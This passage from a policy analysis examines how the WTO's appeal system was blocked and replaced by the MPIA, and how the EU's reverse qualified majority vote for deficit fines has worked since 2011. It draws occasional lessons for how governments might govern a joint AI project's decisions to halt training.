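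The United States is factually right that appeals missed the 90-day deadline. All ten of the later appeals that Bacchus and Lester examined took longer. However, appeals had become more complex, and the DSU has no rule for what happens when one runs late. Lamp thinks members could have avoided years of bitter argument by telling the Appellate Body what to do in that situation. The rule on former members kept some appeals from having to start again with new judges.

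Governments tried to meet these objections before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that would have restated the 90-day limit and confirmed that rulings do not create binding precedent. The United States would not accept it, saying that repeating the rules was pointless until members understood why the Appellate Body had broken them. That condition is hard to meet, and it suggests that procedural faults alone did not explain the block.

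The two sides also disagree about whether to fill the vacancies during reform talks. Colombia, speaking for the 132 members in November 2026, said that the DSU obliges governments to fill them whatever they think of the system. The United States replied that it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while talks went on. Under positive consensus, the vacancies remain unfilled as long as the United States objects.

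### Whether automatic adoption caused the block

In 1988 the European Community said that the loser's veto might seem "illogical" because it let a party judge its own case, but that it was "equally illogical" to make a government accept interpretations of the treaty to which it had never agreed. A ruling settles a dispute, but it also interprets the treaty, and later panels will consult that interpretation. Lamp argues that the WTO's founders tried to separate these functions and failed. They took away the power to block reports and gave the members collectively the "exclusive authority" to adopt official interpretations of the treaty, which they could use to overrule the judges.

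Members have adopted no such interpretation in 30 years. Under GATT, a government that disliked a panel's reading only had to block the report. In the WTO, it has to start a separate procedure and propose a replacement reading. It must then win the support of three-quarters of the members, and in practice all of them. Amending the DSU itself is no easier, since that requires consensus.

American negotiators helped to create this obstacle, closing a route that the United States might have wanted a decade later. A draft of December 1991 simply gave members the authority to interpret the agreements, with majority voting as the normal method. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, later said that his government wanted the decision-making provisions to be unusable because it feared developing countries would use votes to undo what it had won. Lamp finds that the changes between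 the draft and the final text support his account.

The structural argument is that once governments could no longer veto a report or realistically overrule it afterwards, opposition to rulings shifted to the appointment of judges, the only step a single member could still block. The sequence of events fits this argument well. Under GATT, the United States could have blocked each zeroing report without affecting the rest of the system. In the WTO, its remaining veto was over appointments, and using it disabled appeals on every subject.

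But the argument does not explain why the United States put so little effort into obtaining an official interpretation when it put so much into litigation and blocking appointments. Lamp attributes the general failure to obtain such interpretations to several causes besides the voting threshold. Some governments doubted that members should overrule judges at all. Others expected something in return for an interpretation, even one that only restored the original bargain. Members also wanted their committees to remain informal places where nothing they said had legal consequences.

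An easier procedure might not have helped with zeroing either. The EU, Japan, Mexico and others had brought the complaints, so a three-quarters vote would probably have confirmed the rulings the United States wanted to overturn. The United States might have resented losing to other governments less than losing to seven judges, but this is speculation. Every other member had also lost its veto over reports and kept its veto over appointments, yet none of them used it to empty the Appellate Body. Automatic adoption seems to have made the appointment veto much more valuable, but the decision to use it came from American politics, and the United States was powerful enough to withstand its partners' anger.

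### The interim appeal arrangement

Some WTO members have built a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which they notified to the WTO on 30 April 2020. It relies on Article 25 of the DSU, which lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. *Reassessing the MPIA* (Grespan, 2026) explains the legal structure. Grespan advises the EU's mission to the WTO but wrote the paper in his own capacity.

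Participants promise to sign an arbitration agreement in each dispute between them and not to appeal to the non-functioning Appellate Body. If a party challenges the panel's findings, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the appeal, normally within 90 days. The parties must accept the award and notify it to the DSB, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation then apply. The arrangement restores finality to these appeals without a DSB vote on adoption, positive or negative. If neither party appeals, the DSB can adopt the panel report in the usual way.

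Participants also choose the arbitrators by consensus, but the arbitrators have no fixed terms. If participants failed to agree on replacements, the existing arbitrators would presumably stay in the pool, so an objector could not empty it by blocking new appointments. In 2025 the participants renewed half of the pool, several months later than planned. Whether members stay on when states cannot agree on replacements would also matter for an AI project's technical body.

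The MPIA had 61 participants by March 2026, accounting for about 60% of world trade. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 names, including the EU, China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The total of 61 counts the EU's 27 member states separately. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye are not on the list.

Arbitrators have decided two appeals under the MPIA, one about Colombian duties on frozen fries and the other about Chinese patent litigation. They decided a third, about Turkish rules on medicines, under a similar agreement that the EU and Türkiye made for that dispute. The EU was a party to all three. According to Grespan, the arbitrators met the 90-day limit each time, partly by addressing only the issues they needed to resolve. This suggests that the Appellate Body could have worked faster, although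 three cases are a small sample.

There have been only three appeals under the arrangement in six years, compared with at least 34 appeals into the void. The WTO's director-general has argued that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because the arrangement succeeds whenever participants accept a panel report or settle. *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, a study of disputes from 2020 to 2022, describes two such cases, over European steel safeguards and Costa Rican restrictions on avocados, in which the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal and then did not appeal.

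The MPIA cannot bind a government that stays out, because Article 25 requires both parties to consent. Joining is only a political commitment, and participants are legally bound only by the agreement they sign in each dispute. An outsider can wait until it loses and then decide whether to block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. Governments that expect to lose important cases therefore have good reason not to join, and participants can do little to change this, as the EU's unsuccessful offers to Indonesia show.

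### Reform talks and retaliation without permission

In June 2022 ministers agreed to restore a working dispute system by the end of 2024. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led informal talks that produced a text of more than 50 pages. It proposed an advisory group that could recommend treating a disputed interpretation as unpersuasive, to give governments more control over the law. Formal talks under Usha Dwarka-Canabady followed but missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported movement on dispute settlement between December 2024 and September 2026, and no meaningful outcome from the reform discussions at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon.

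Members have since returned to the subject in information sessions. At a session on 27 October 2026, they considered making panel reports final. Without a right of appeal, a losing government could not suspend a report's adoption, but nobody could correct a badly reasoned report either. The change would also require American consent.

Some governments no longer intend to wait for the DSB before they retaliate. Brazil's government has authorised itself to act against countries that file what it calls an "empty appeal" while the Appellate Body remains inoperative. This is hard to reconcile with the promise in Article 23 of the DSU not to retaliate alone.

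In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on duties of 25% and 12.5% that the United States had imposed under Section 301, the same statute that had prompted the bargain of 1991. The United States blocked this first request but cannot block a second. If Brazil wins, the United States can prevent authorised retaliation by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, as IELP Blog's *Can Brazil's WTO Complaint on the Section 301 Tariffs Avoid Being Undermined* (2026) points out. Brazil could then retaliate under its own law.

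## Reverse qualified majority voting in the EU's 2011 fiscal rules

Until 2011, a minority of EU governments could protect another government from budget sanctions by withholding their votes. The government facing sanctions could not block them by itself, unlike a government facing an adverse ruling under GATT. EU law requires governments to avoid excessive deficits, which normally means an annual budget deficit of no more than 3% of GDP and a public debt of no more than 60%. The Stability and Growth Pact, agreed in 1997, added detail and deadlines to the procedure for enforcing these limits. The Council could eventually fine a euro-area government that stayed above them, but it had to vote in favour of every step towards a fine.

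### The failed votes of November 2003

The procedure broke down when the Commission tried to use it against France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area. The Commission recommended that the Council find that both countries had done too little about their deficits and give them formal notice to do more, the last stage before sanctions. This required a two-thirds majority, excluding the country concerned. On 25 November 2003 the recommendations did not get that majority, and the Council instead adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold. Tomášek (2014), in *The Crisis of the Economic and Monetary Union and Its Solution*, reports that critics feared this would set a precedent for breaking other EU rules. Many economists had some sympathy with leniency towards the countries they saw as the engine of the European economy.

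The Commission sued the Council in January 2004, and the Court of Justice ruled that July. It annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had unlawfully used them to suspend the procedure and rewrite its earlier recommendations. But it dismissed the complaint about the failed votes as inadmissible. When a recommendation does not get the required majority, the Council has taken no decision, so there is nothing to annul. The Commission should have sued the Council for failing to act. The Court also held that the Council could still adopt the recommendations after the procedure's deadlines had expired, because those deadlines were meant to speed the procedure up.

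The Commission had therefore succeeded in challenging the Council's actions but not its failure to act. A missed deadline neither ended the procedure nor produced a decision, so governments that wanted to avoid a decision could let the time run out.

Governments then loosened the rules in 2005, giving the Council longer deadlines and widening the exception for bad economic times. This exception had originally depended on a measured fall in GDP. Antpöhler (2012), in *Emergenz der europäischen Wirtschaftsregierung*, writes that governments replaced this test, largely under German pressure, with a vaguer one that very low growth could also satisfy.

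### How the debt crisis led to the Six-Pack

The banking crisis of 2007 and 2008 became a government debt crisis, and 24 of the EU's 27 members were in the excessive deficit procedure by 2011, according to the European Commission's press release *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). Several governments had entered the crisis with high debts, which Antpöhler attributes partly to weak enforcement. In autumn 2010 the Commission proposed six laws, known as the Six-Pack. A task force under Herman Van Rompuy, the president of the European Council, reached similar conclusions that October.

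The Council approved the package unanimously in 2011. In the European Parliament, conservatives and liberals provided the majority for most of it. Governments had argued about automatic sanctions since the start of the monetary union. They now agreed to make it harder for themselves to block fines, while most of them were breaching the limits.

The new voting rule for fines is in *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011*, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 16 November 2011. According to its preamble, "the role of the Council should be limited" in decisions on sanctions. The regulation uses reverse qualified majority voting to limit that role.

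### From a finding to a fine in 30 days

Article 6 of the regulation sets out how the Council fines a euro-area state:

1. The Council finds that the state has not taken effective action to correct its excessive deficit. This finding is a positive vote under Article 126(8) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).
2. The state has 10 days to send the Commission a reasoned request for a smaller fine or none.
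3. Within 20 days of the finding, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2% of the state's GDP in the preceding year.
4. The Council then has 10 days to reject the recommendation by qualified majority.
5. If it does not, the decision "shall be deemed to be adopted by the Council".

The fine therefore takes effect no more than 30 days after the finding, even if ministers never meet or vote. The 10-day objection window opens when the Commission adopts its recommendation, not when governments receive it, so they have little time to consult at home. Antpöhler puts Germany's 2011 GDP at about €2.5 trillion, which would have made its fine €5 billion. He notes that sanctions this large far exceed what the Court of Justice can impose on a government that ignores its judgments.

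The regulation also introduced two milder sanctions with the same 10-day window. A state that drifts from its medium-term budget target and ignores a warning may have to deposit 0.2% of GDP with the Commission, which pays interest on it. If the state then runs an excessive deficit, the deposit stops earning interest. If it still takes no effective action, the deposit becomes the fine.

The regulation does not use reverse voting for every sanction. If a government misreports its debt or deficit, deliberately or through serious negligence, the Council "may decide" to fine it up to 0.2% of GDP, but the fine takes effect only if the Council votes for it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase this fine. A plausible reason for requiring a vote is that a fine for misreporting rests on the Commission's own investigation, whereas the Council has already found the state at fault by the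 time the Commission recommends a fine for an excessive deficit.

### Amendment and cancellation

The Council can also, by qualified majority, amend the Commission's recommendation for a fine and adopt its own version. This power weakens the Commission's position, because governments that cannot agree to drop a fine may still agree to reduce it. Suppose rejection takes 15 states and only 12 want no fine, but another four would prefer half the amount. If the 16 have enough population between them, they can halve the fine. Without the power to amend, the full fine would stand. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model could not amend the proposal put to them.

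The Commission can recommend that the Council reduce or cancel the fine, either because of exceptional economic circumstances or in response to the state's request. Article 6 does not make clear which vote then applies. Under that article, "the decision imposing a fine" stands unless the Council rejects it, and a decision to cancel a fine does not impose one. But when the Commission recommended cancelling fines for Spain and Portugal in 2016, it stated that the reverse vote applied to its recommendations on the fine. On that reading, governments that want a fine against the Commission's advice need a qualified majority to amend the recommendation.

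The reverse vote therefore protects whatever the Commission recommends, whether severe or lenient. A state facing a fine has more to gain from persuading the Commission than from persuading other governments, and has 10 days to make its request. The same would be true of an AI project's technical body if it could recommend lifting a halt as well as imposing one.

### The steps that keep a positive vote

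The reverse vote covers only the decisions that the Six-Pack created. As Antpöhler explains, the Treaty steps that come before them still need a qualified majority in favour.

| Step towards a fine | Vote in the Council | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive deficit exists (Article 126(6) TFEU) | Positive | No procedure against the state |
| Recommendation to correct it (Article 126(7)) | Positive | No deadline for the state to miss |
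| No effective action (Article 126(8)) | Positive | No basis for a fine |
| Fine (Article 6 of the regulation) | Reverse | Fine stands after 10 days |

Reverse qualified majority voting would not have changed the outcome for France and Germany in 2003. The recommendations that the Council failed to adopt that year included the finding of no effective action, which still needs a majority in favor. Without that finding, the Commission could not recommend a fine under Article 6, and the period for the Council to object would never begin.

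Antpöhler still expects the reverse vote to matter, because he thinks governments are more willing to find a partner at fault than to fine it. This is plausible when a finding carries no immediate penalty. But under the reverse vote, a finding leads to a fine within 30 days unless a large majority intervenes, and ministers know this when they vote on the finding. Governments have more reason to resist the finding if they can no longer easily stop the fine, much as the United States turned to blocking WTO appointments once it could no longer block reports.

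The Six-Pack left in place the Treaty's older procedure for fines, under Article 126(11). It allows larger fines, but the Council must first give the state formal notice, and it must vote in favour of both the notice and the fine. The Commission can therefore pursue either a smaller fine that is hard for the Council to block or a larger one that the Council must approve.

A deposit without interest needs fewer steps than a fine. Antpöhler argues that in particularly serious cases the Commission can impose one without any Council finding, provided the Council does not reject the deposit. The wording is loose enough to allow this reading, but the legislators probably did not intend it. The Commission's 20 days run from "the Council's decision", which implies that the Council must first make one, and the preamble also links the deposit to a Council finding that an excessive deficit exists.

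The Six-Pack took reverse voting furthest in a separate procedure for economic imbalances, such as large trade deficits or rapid growth in private debt. Under Regulations 1174/2011 and 1176/2011, the Council's finding that a state has not followed its correction plan stands unless a qualified majority rejects it, and the same rule applies to the sanction that follows. The Commission can therefore take a case from a finding of non-compliance to a sanction without a vote in favour at either step. This is the nearest EU equivalent to the WTO's chain of negative-consensus decisions.

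### What the Fiscal Compact adds

Governments tried to close the gap for deficits in a separate treaty. On 2 March 2012, all EU members except the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic, 25 in total, signed the Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance, better known as the Fiscal Compact. In Article 7, the euro-area signatories promise to support the Commission's proposals and recommendations when it considers that a euro-area country has breached the deficit limit, unless a qualified majority of the signatories in the euro area opposes the step.

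The promise also covers the findings that still need a positive vote. Governments first have to establish whether a qualified majority opposes the recommendation. If not, even those who oppose it are supposed to vote in favour. The voting rule itself stays the same, because only a revision of the EU treaties could change it. Had Article 7 applied in 2003, governments that wanted to spare France and Germany would have had to find a qualified majority against the Commission's recommendations or else vote for them.

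A promise to vote for a recommendation is a weak substitute for a reverse vote. If a government breaks its promise and votes no, its vote still counts and the recommendation can fail. Abstentions can also defeat a recommendation, because it still needs votes in favour. The Fiscal Compact lets the Court of Justice check whether governments have written its balanced-budget rule into national law, but Antpöhler points out that the Court's role ends there. He concludes that the few parts of the treaty that go beyond the Six-Pack are hard to enforce.

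Article 7 is also limited to procedures based on the deficit. Since the Six-Pack, the Council can open one because of debt alone, if a state's debt is above 60% of GDP and not falling fast enough. In those cases governments have made no promise about the findings, but the vote on the fine is still reversed.

### Who could save a fine on Belgium

Suppose the Council has found that Belgium took no effective action, and the Commission has recommended a fine. Only euro area members vote on it. There have been 21 since Bulgaria joined in January 2026, and the Council disregards Belgium's vote, which leaves 20.

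The regulation uses the definition of a qualified majority in Article 238(3)(b) TFEU, which requires 72% of the voting states, representing 65% of their population, rather than the usual 55% of states. Opponents of the fine therefore need 15 of the 20 voting states, since 72% of 20 is 14.4. The 20 states have about 346 million people, so the 15 must also represent roughly 225 million. The finding that Belgium took no effective action needs only the usual 55% of states.

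| Decision about Belgium | States needed | Population needed | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of no effective action (positive vote) | 11 of 20 | 65% | Any ten states, or three with over 35% of the population |
| Rejection of the fine (reverse vote) | 15 of 20 | 65% | Any six states, or two with over 35% of the population |

Two large states can be enough to keep the fine in place. Germany has about 84 million people and France 69 million, together 44% of the voting population. Germany and Italy, Germany and Spain, or France and Italy would also be enough. France and Spain have only 34% between them and would need a third state. The usual rule that a blocking minority must include an extra member does not apply here, because it belongs to the 55% definition of a qualified majority and not to the 72% definition used here.

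Small states can keep the fine in place if enough of them act together. Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia have about 2% of the voting population. If all six decline to reject the fine, the other 14 states are one state short of the majority needed to block it, even though they represent 98% of that population. The six don't have to attend the vote, since the threshold is a share of all 20 states.

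These numbers vary with the country facing the fine. If it were Germany, any two of France, Italy and Spain could keep the fine in place, because Germany's population would no longer count towards the total. Only the country concerned loses its vote, so other governments with excessive deficits can still vote. They have an interest in leniency, but to block a fine they would need the support of most of the euro area.

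The 72% threshold has the opposite effect when the vote is reversed. The Treaty requires it when the Council is not acting on a formal Commission proposal, which protects states by making it harder to adopt a decision against them. In the regulation, the same threshold makes it harder to reject a fine. With a 55% threshold, 11 states could have rejected the fine on Belgium, and keeping it in place would have taken ten small states instead of six. Drafters who reverse a voting rule should therefore check which side each part of the old threshold was meant to protect.

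### Whether ordinary EU law can reverse the vote

The Six-Pack is secondary law, which the EU adopts under powers in its treaties. It is doubtful that such law can reverse the Council's voting rule, because Article 16(3) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) requires the Council to act by qualified majority "except where the Treaties provide otherwise", and the treaties do not mention a reverse vote. Palmstorfer (2014), in *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'*, examines whether the method is compatible with the treaties. He describes the legislators as responding to design faults in the Treaty's own provisions as well as to the Pact's weak performance. That explains why they wanted the rule, but the normal way to fix a fault in a treaty is to amend the treaty.

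Two German lawyers, Jürgen Bast and Florian Rödl, concluded that the rule was unlawful. Their opinion, which they wrote for a labour-law institute, concerned the sanctions for economic imbalances in Regulation 1174/2011. In a summary of it, Rödl (2012), in *Kompetenzverstoß der Europäischen Union*, makes three arguments against the reverse vote:

- Each EU institution decides for itself how it takes decisions, so the Parliament had no business helping to set the Council's voting rule.
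- Article 16(3) TEU requires a qualified majority to support a decision. It is not enough for a qualified majority to play some part in the procedure, as it does when the Council needs one to reject a fine.
- The treaties divide powers between the institutions, and legislation may not change that balance. The Council remains the formal author of the sanction, and a state that challenged it in court would have to sue the Council. In substance, however, the Council has only a veto with a time limit, and the Commission makes the decision.

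Because these arguments concern how the Council decides rather than what it decides, Rödl extends them to the fines and deposits in Regulation 1173/2011. The opinion also argued that the EU could not create any sanctions for general economic policy. That objection is weaker against fines for excessive deficits, which the Treaty expressly provides for.

Antpöhler defends the reverse vote against each argument, though he acknowledges that almost all German legal writers disagreed. In his view, the Council's right to organise itself covers the mechanics of voting, not the size of the majority. On Article 16(3), he notes that the treaties generally make it easier to relax a voting requirement than to tighten one. He also argues that Article 136 TFEU, which allows the euro area to strengthen budgetary discipline, implicitly permits the reverse vote. People had long seen automatic sanctions as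 the obvious way to strengthen discipline, so he thinks the article must allow them.

He adds two limits. First, introducing a reverse vote should require unanimity, because the treaty provisions that let governments relax voting rules require it. The Council did adopt the Six-Pack unanimously. Second, the Council must keep a real role. He considers its power to reject a recommendation by qualified majority just sufficient, because each decision can still be traced back to the Council. He also accepts that a reverse vote on states outside the euro area would be unlawful, because Article 136 applies only to the euro area. One provision of Regulation 1176/2011 provides for such a vote, and he would read it as covering euro-area states only.

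The argument from Article 136 is the weakest part of this defence, because that article does not mention voting thresholds but would have to override one that sets them. The comparison with the treaties' own shortcuts is also imperfect. They let governments move from unanimity to a qualified majority, whereas the reverse vote lets a decision stand with the support of a small minority. Antpöhler concedes that the treaties do not expressly provide for such a vote. One of the shortcuts also gives every national parliament a chance to object, which the Six-Pack did not.

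His case about the balance between institutions is stronger for deficits than for economic imbalances. Before the Commission can recommend a fine under Regulation 1173/2011, the Council has to find by positive vote that the state took no effective action, so the preamble calls the sanctions "an integral follow-up" to measures the Council has already adopted. That description is hard to apply to the imbalance procedure, because there the finding, like the fine, can stand without a vote.

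A broader objection concerns democracy. Antpöhler reports that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, debating the crisis with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in November 2011, accused the EU of becoming an autocratic "super-Europe" run by experts and gave the Six-Pack as an example. Scharpf feared that European institutions could use sanctions to interfere in national education, health and wage policy, where voters expect their own governments to decide. Antpöhler answers that the Treaty permits only broad guidelines, so the EU could criticise the general direction of wages but not a particular pay settlement. He admits, though, that the regulations are vague enough to permit more in theory.

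Scharpf's worry applies less directly to deficits, because the 3% limit is public and a national parliament can choose how to adjust taxes and spending to meet it. But the reverse vote makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a fine. Ministers can tell voters that they never approved it, and the Commission can point out that the decision was legally the Council's. The regulation lets a committee of the European Parliament question both institutions and offer the fined state a hearing, but the committee cannot stop the fine.

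Rödl notes that any member state, not only the one facing a sanction, could challenge the sanction in court and contest the underlying regulation at the same time. The dispute over the regulation is therefore most likely to reach the Court of Justice after a fine, since the fined government would have a strong reason to raise it. States founding a joint AI project could avoid this problem by writing the reverse vote into the founding treaty. Otherwise, uncertainty about whether a halt was legal would encourage continued training during the legal dispute.

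### Smaller fines after 2024

Large fines may be harder to use than small ones, and a recent reform cut the fines under the older Treaty route, in which the fine itself needs a positive vote. A Council regulation of April 2024 set these fines at up to 0.05% of GDP for each six-month period, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2024). The state pays every six months until the Council judges that it has taken effective action. The reverse-vote fine in Regulation 1173/2011 remained at 0.2% of GDP, so the fines under the two routes no longer matched.

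The Commission proposed to align them in October 2025. The Council approved its negotiating position that December, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). This text keeps the reverse vote, the 10-day objection window and the power to amend. It removes both kinds of deposit and the paragraph that lets the Commission recommend cancelling a fine.

| Fine | Vote on the fine | Amount |
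|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1173/2011, original text | Reverse | 0.2% of GDP, once |
| Treaty route since 2024 | Positive | Up to 0.05% every six months |
| Council's position, December 2025 | Reverse | Up to 0.02% every six months |

For a country with a GDP of €1 trillion, the original fine is €2 billion. Under the Council's position, the country would pay at most €200 million every six months and would need five years to reach the same total. It could reach that total in two years on the Treaty route. The Council says the lower amounts would remove an obstacle to using sanctions. With this change, the fine that is easier to impose is also the smaller one. If the Commission proposes a fine through the Treaty route, the reverse-vote fine no longer applies, so a state would not pay both.

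Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 June 2026. Bion, in *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council on reform* (2026), reports that sanctions will be "gradual, less severe, but more automatic", and that both institutions still had to approve the agreement. The member states' ambassadors were due to consider the final compromise text for confirmation on 24 June, a step towards formal adoption, according to the listing for the Council of the European Union's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) No 1173/2011 and (EU) No 473/2013* (2026). The reverse vote has probably survived, since it was in the Council's position and sanctions could hardly become more automatic without it.

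If the final text follows the Council's position, the Commission will lose its express power to recommend cancelling the fine but gain discretion over the amount, because "up to" 0.02% allows it to ask for a very small fine. At present, a government pays once if the Council does not reject the fine within 10 days. Under the Council's text, it would keep paying every six months until the Council assessed that it had taken effective action, so inaction by the Council would prolong the fine as well as impose it.

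## What happened when the EU's reverse vote was used

The Council has never fined a government for an excessive deficit, although the 2011 regulation made such fines hard for governments to block. It came closest in the summer of 2016, with Spain and Portugal. The Commission recommended cancelling both fines, and under the reverse vote that recommendation stood because a qualified majority of governments did not reject it.

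### Spain and Portugal in 2016

Portugal and Spain had been in the excessive deficit procedure since 2009, and the Council had already postponed Portugal's deadline by two years and Spain's by four. In 2015, Portugal ran a deficit of 4.4% of GDP against a target of 2.5%. Spain's was 5.1% against an interim target of 4.2%, after the government had relaxed its budget.

The case then took four weeks:

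- 12 July: The Council found, by positive vote, that neither country had taken effective action.
- 18 July: Portugal asked the Commission to recommend a fine of zero. Spain made a request of its own.
- 27 July: The Commission recommended cancelling both fines, which opened the 10-day objection window.
- 8 August: The window closed at midnight. No qualified majority had opposed the recommendations, so they became decisions of the Council.
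- 9 August: The Council confirmed the result and issued the formal texts.

The Council had until the Monday to reverse the proposal, presumably because the tenth day after the recommendation was a Saturday. The Portugal News (2016) reported that the Commission's proposal "was automatically adopted", while the Council's press statement described the same event as a choice by ministers not to reverse it. Both descriptions are correct because the regulation counts silence as a decision.

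The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) cancels Portugal's fine in its first article, although its title describes it as a decision "on imposing a fine". Portugal would otherwise have owed €358.7 million, or 0.2% of its 2015 GDP. Spain, with an economy about six times as large, would have owed around €2 billion.

Governments could still have imposed a fine. Transparency International EU pointed out that ministers could raise the amount from zero to as much as 0.2% of GDP, but only by qualified majority. With 19 countries then in the euro area and the country concerned excluded, that meant 13 of 18 governments, representing 65% of the population. France and Italy together had enough people to block an increase, and The Local (2016) named both among the habitual overspenders that opposed sanctions. No government seems to have tried to raise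 the amount. Bion (2016) reports in *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* that Peter Kazimír, the Slovak finance minister who chaired the talks, acknowledged that governments did not want to reverse the Commission's proposals.

A positive vote would probably have produced the same result, since there was no majority for a fine either. The two rules could have led to different results only if the Commission had recommended the full amount. Opponents would then have needed the 13 governments to block it. They might have had enough support, because Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs, told his colleagues that there was a broad consensus in Europe for cancelling the fines.

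### The reasons for cancelling the fines

Exceptional economic circumstances could have justified cancelling the fine, but the Council ruled them out in its decision on Portugal, whose economy had been recovering since 2013. The only remaining ground for cancelling the fine was the government's own request.

Portugal cited its past savings and reforms, promised to correct the deficit that year, and argued that a fine would make this harder. It also mentioned the uncertainty after the United Kingdom's vote to leave the EU a few weeks earlier. The Council accepted the first two points. Portugal had cut its deficit by more than 5% of GDP between 2010 and 2014, excluding one-off items, and had completed the reforms attached to its bailout. It now promised to keep spending worth 0.2% of GDP frozen for as long as necessary and to make a structural adjustment (an improvement in the budget after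 allowing for the economic cycle) of at least 0.6% of GDP in 2017, instead of the 0.35% it had planned.

The Council did not accept that a fine would get in the way of correcting the deficit, because 0.2% of GDP was too small. On the British referendum, it said only that it was aware of the uncertainty.

In public, Moscovici gave more political reasons. "Sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public," he told reporters, adding that they were not the best approach when doubts about Europe were widespread. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, interviewed 22 officials from the Commission and national governments about this and earlier cases. One Commission official said that a fine on countries just emerging from such a crisis would have been impossible to explain. Some in the Commission also worried that fines would add to the countries' budget problems,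 the argument the Council had dismissed in its decision. A minority around Valdis Dombrovskis, the vice-president responsible for the euro, wanted fines to keep the rules credible.

The leniency can reasonably be defended. A fine adds to the deficit it is meant to punish, and both governments had cooperated with the procedure instead of challenging it. The Council still set new deadlines, 2016 for Portugal and 2018 for Spain, and required both to report on their measures by 15 October. Portugal met its deadline and left the procedure in 2017. Spain left in 2019, after ten years.

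The timing weakens the case for sparing Portugal a fine. The Council rewarded the country for savings made mostly under its bailout programme, and noted in the same decision that progress had stalled once the programme ended. Those savings therefore came before the failure that called for the fine. If a proposer can always look further back for a good record, it will find one for almost any government.

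### Belgium and France

The Commission had avoided fines in two earlier cases without a Council vote on them. The first was Belgium, which missed its 2012 deadline for correcting its deficit. This was partly because rescuing the bank Dexia cost 0.8% of GDP, but the Commission calculated that Belgium would have missed the target anyway. In 2013 the Council found that Belgium had not taken effective action. The regulation then required the Commission to recommend either imposing a fine or cancelling it, but the Commission made no recommendation.

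Olli Rehn, the commissioner responsible, argued that a fine would be retroactive. The regulation had entered into force only in December 2011, and Belgium's failures dated largely from 2010 and 2011, when it had no fully operational government. Officials told Sacher that the Commission's lawyers had doubts as well, and that a court case or a refusal to pay might have discredited the new rules. They also thought France might have influenced the decision. France was about to receive two more years to correct its own deficit, so a fine on Belgium would have looked inconsistent.

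The legal worry was serious, but it was a reason to recommend a fine of zero, as the Commission did three years later. Instead, the Commission made no recommendation, so the matter never reached the Council and other governments had nothing to reject or amend. The period for objecting starts only when the Commission acts, and the regulation sets no consequence if it misses its 20-day deadline. If the technical body of a joint AI project decided not to recommend a halt, governments that wanted one would be in the same position unless the rules gave them another way to start the procedure.

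In France's case, the Commission stopped one step earlier. By 2015 it had to judge whether France had made the budget effort the Council had asked for in 2013. One calculation showed that it had, and another showed a shortfall of 0.2% of GDP. The Commission concluded that the available information "does not allow to conclude that the recommended effort has not been delivered". This double negative meant that the Commission did not have to propose a finding against France and could recommend another extension.

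Dombrovskis and about half a dozen other commissioners had wanted to find that France had not taken effective action. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, sided with Moscovici, though France got two extra years instead of three as a concession to the other side. When reporters later asked Juncker why France had escaped sanctions, he replied, "because it is France". He may have been joking, and the figures were borderline.

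| Case | Finding of no effective action | Commission's recommendation on a fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2013 | Yes | None | No vote on a fine |
| France, 2015 | No | None | Two more years |
| Spain and Portugal, 2016 | Yes | Cancel | Zero fine by reverse vote |

### Fines for misreported statistics

The Council has, however, fined two governments for misreporting their debt or deficit, under Article 8 of the same regulation. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018. These appear to be the only fines the Council has imposed under the regulation. Article 8 has no reverse vote, so each fine needed a qualified majority in favour. According to the summary of the Spanish case on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the Commission calculates the fine but the Council "has the final say on its imposition and size".

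The Spanish case began in May 2012, when Spain reported that its regions had spent about €4.5 billion more than it had declared. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had published Spain's deficit for 2011 a few weeks earlier. Investigators traced €1.9 billion of the correction to Valencia, where the regional audit office had failed to record health spending even though the region's court of auditors had publicly reported the omission. They called this serious negligence. The Commission considered only what Spanish authorities had done since the regulation entered into force on 13 December 2011, and so avoided the problem of retroactivity that it had raised over Belgium. Austria's case also concerned a regional government, in Salzburg.

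These fines were probably easier to support because they required no judgment about economic policy, only a finding on whether an office had recorded the spending. Regional officials were at fault, and the sums were small. Spain's fine was less than 1% of the fine it might have faced a year later for its deficit. Every government in the euro area also relies on the others' figures, so few had a reason to defend false ones.

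There are only two cases, but they show that sanctions can pass even when they require a positive vote. Governments voted for fines when the Commission was willing to propose them. The reverse vote could not produce a fine without a Commission proposal.

### Enforcement up to 2026

In 2018 Italy's new government, a coalition of two Eurosceptic parties, openly rejected the EU's budget rules. The Commission considered a deficit procedure but held back as the government became more cooperative. The EU suspended its fiscal requirements in 2020 because of the pandemic, and reformed rules took effect in 2024.

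That July the Council opened procedures against seven countries, including France, Italy and Belgium, and it added Austria a year later. In 2024 and 2025 it also found that Romania had not taken effective action, but the regulation's fines do not apply to Romania because it does not use the euro. No euro-area government appears to have received such a finding since Spain and Portugal, so the Commission has had no occasion to recommend another fine for an excessive deficit.

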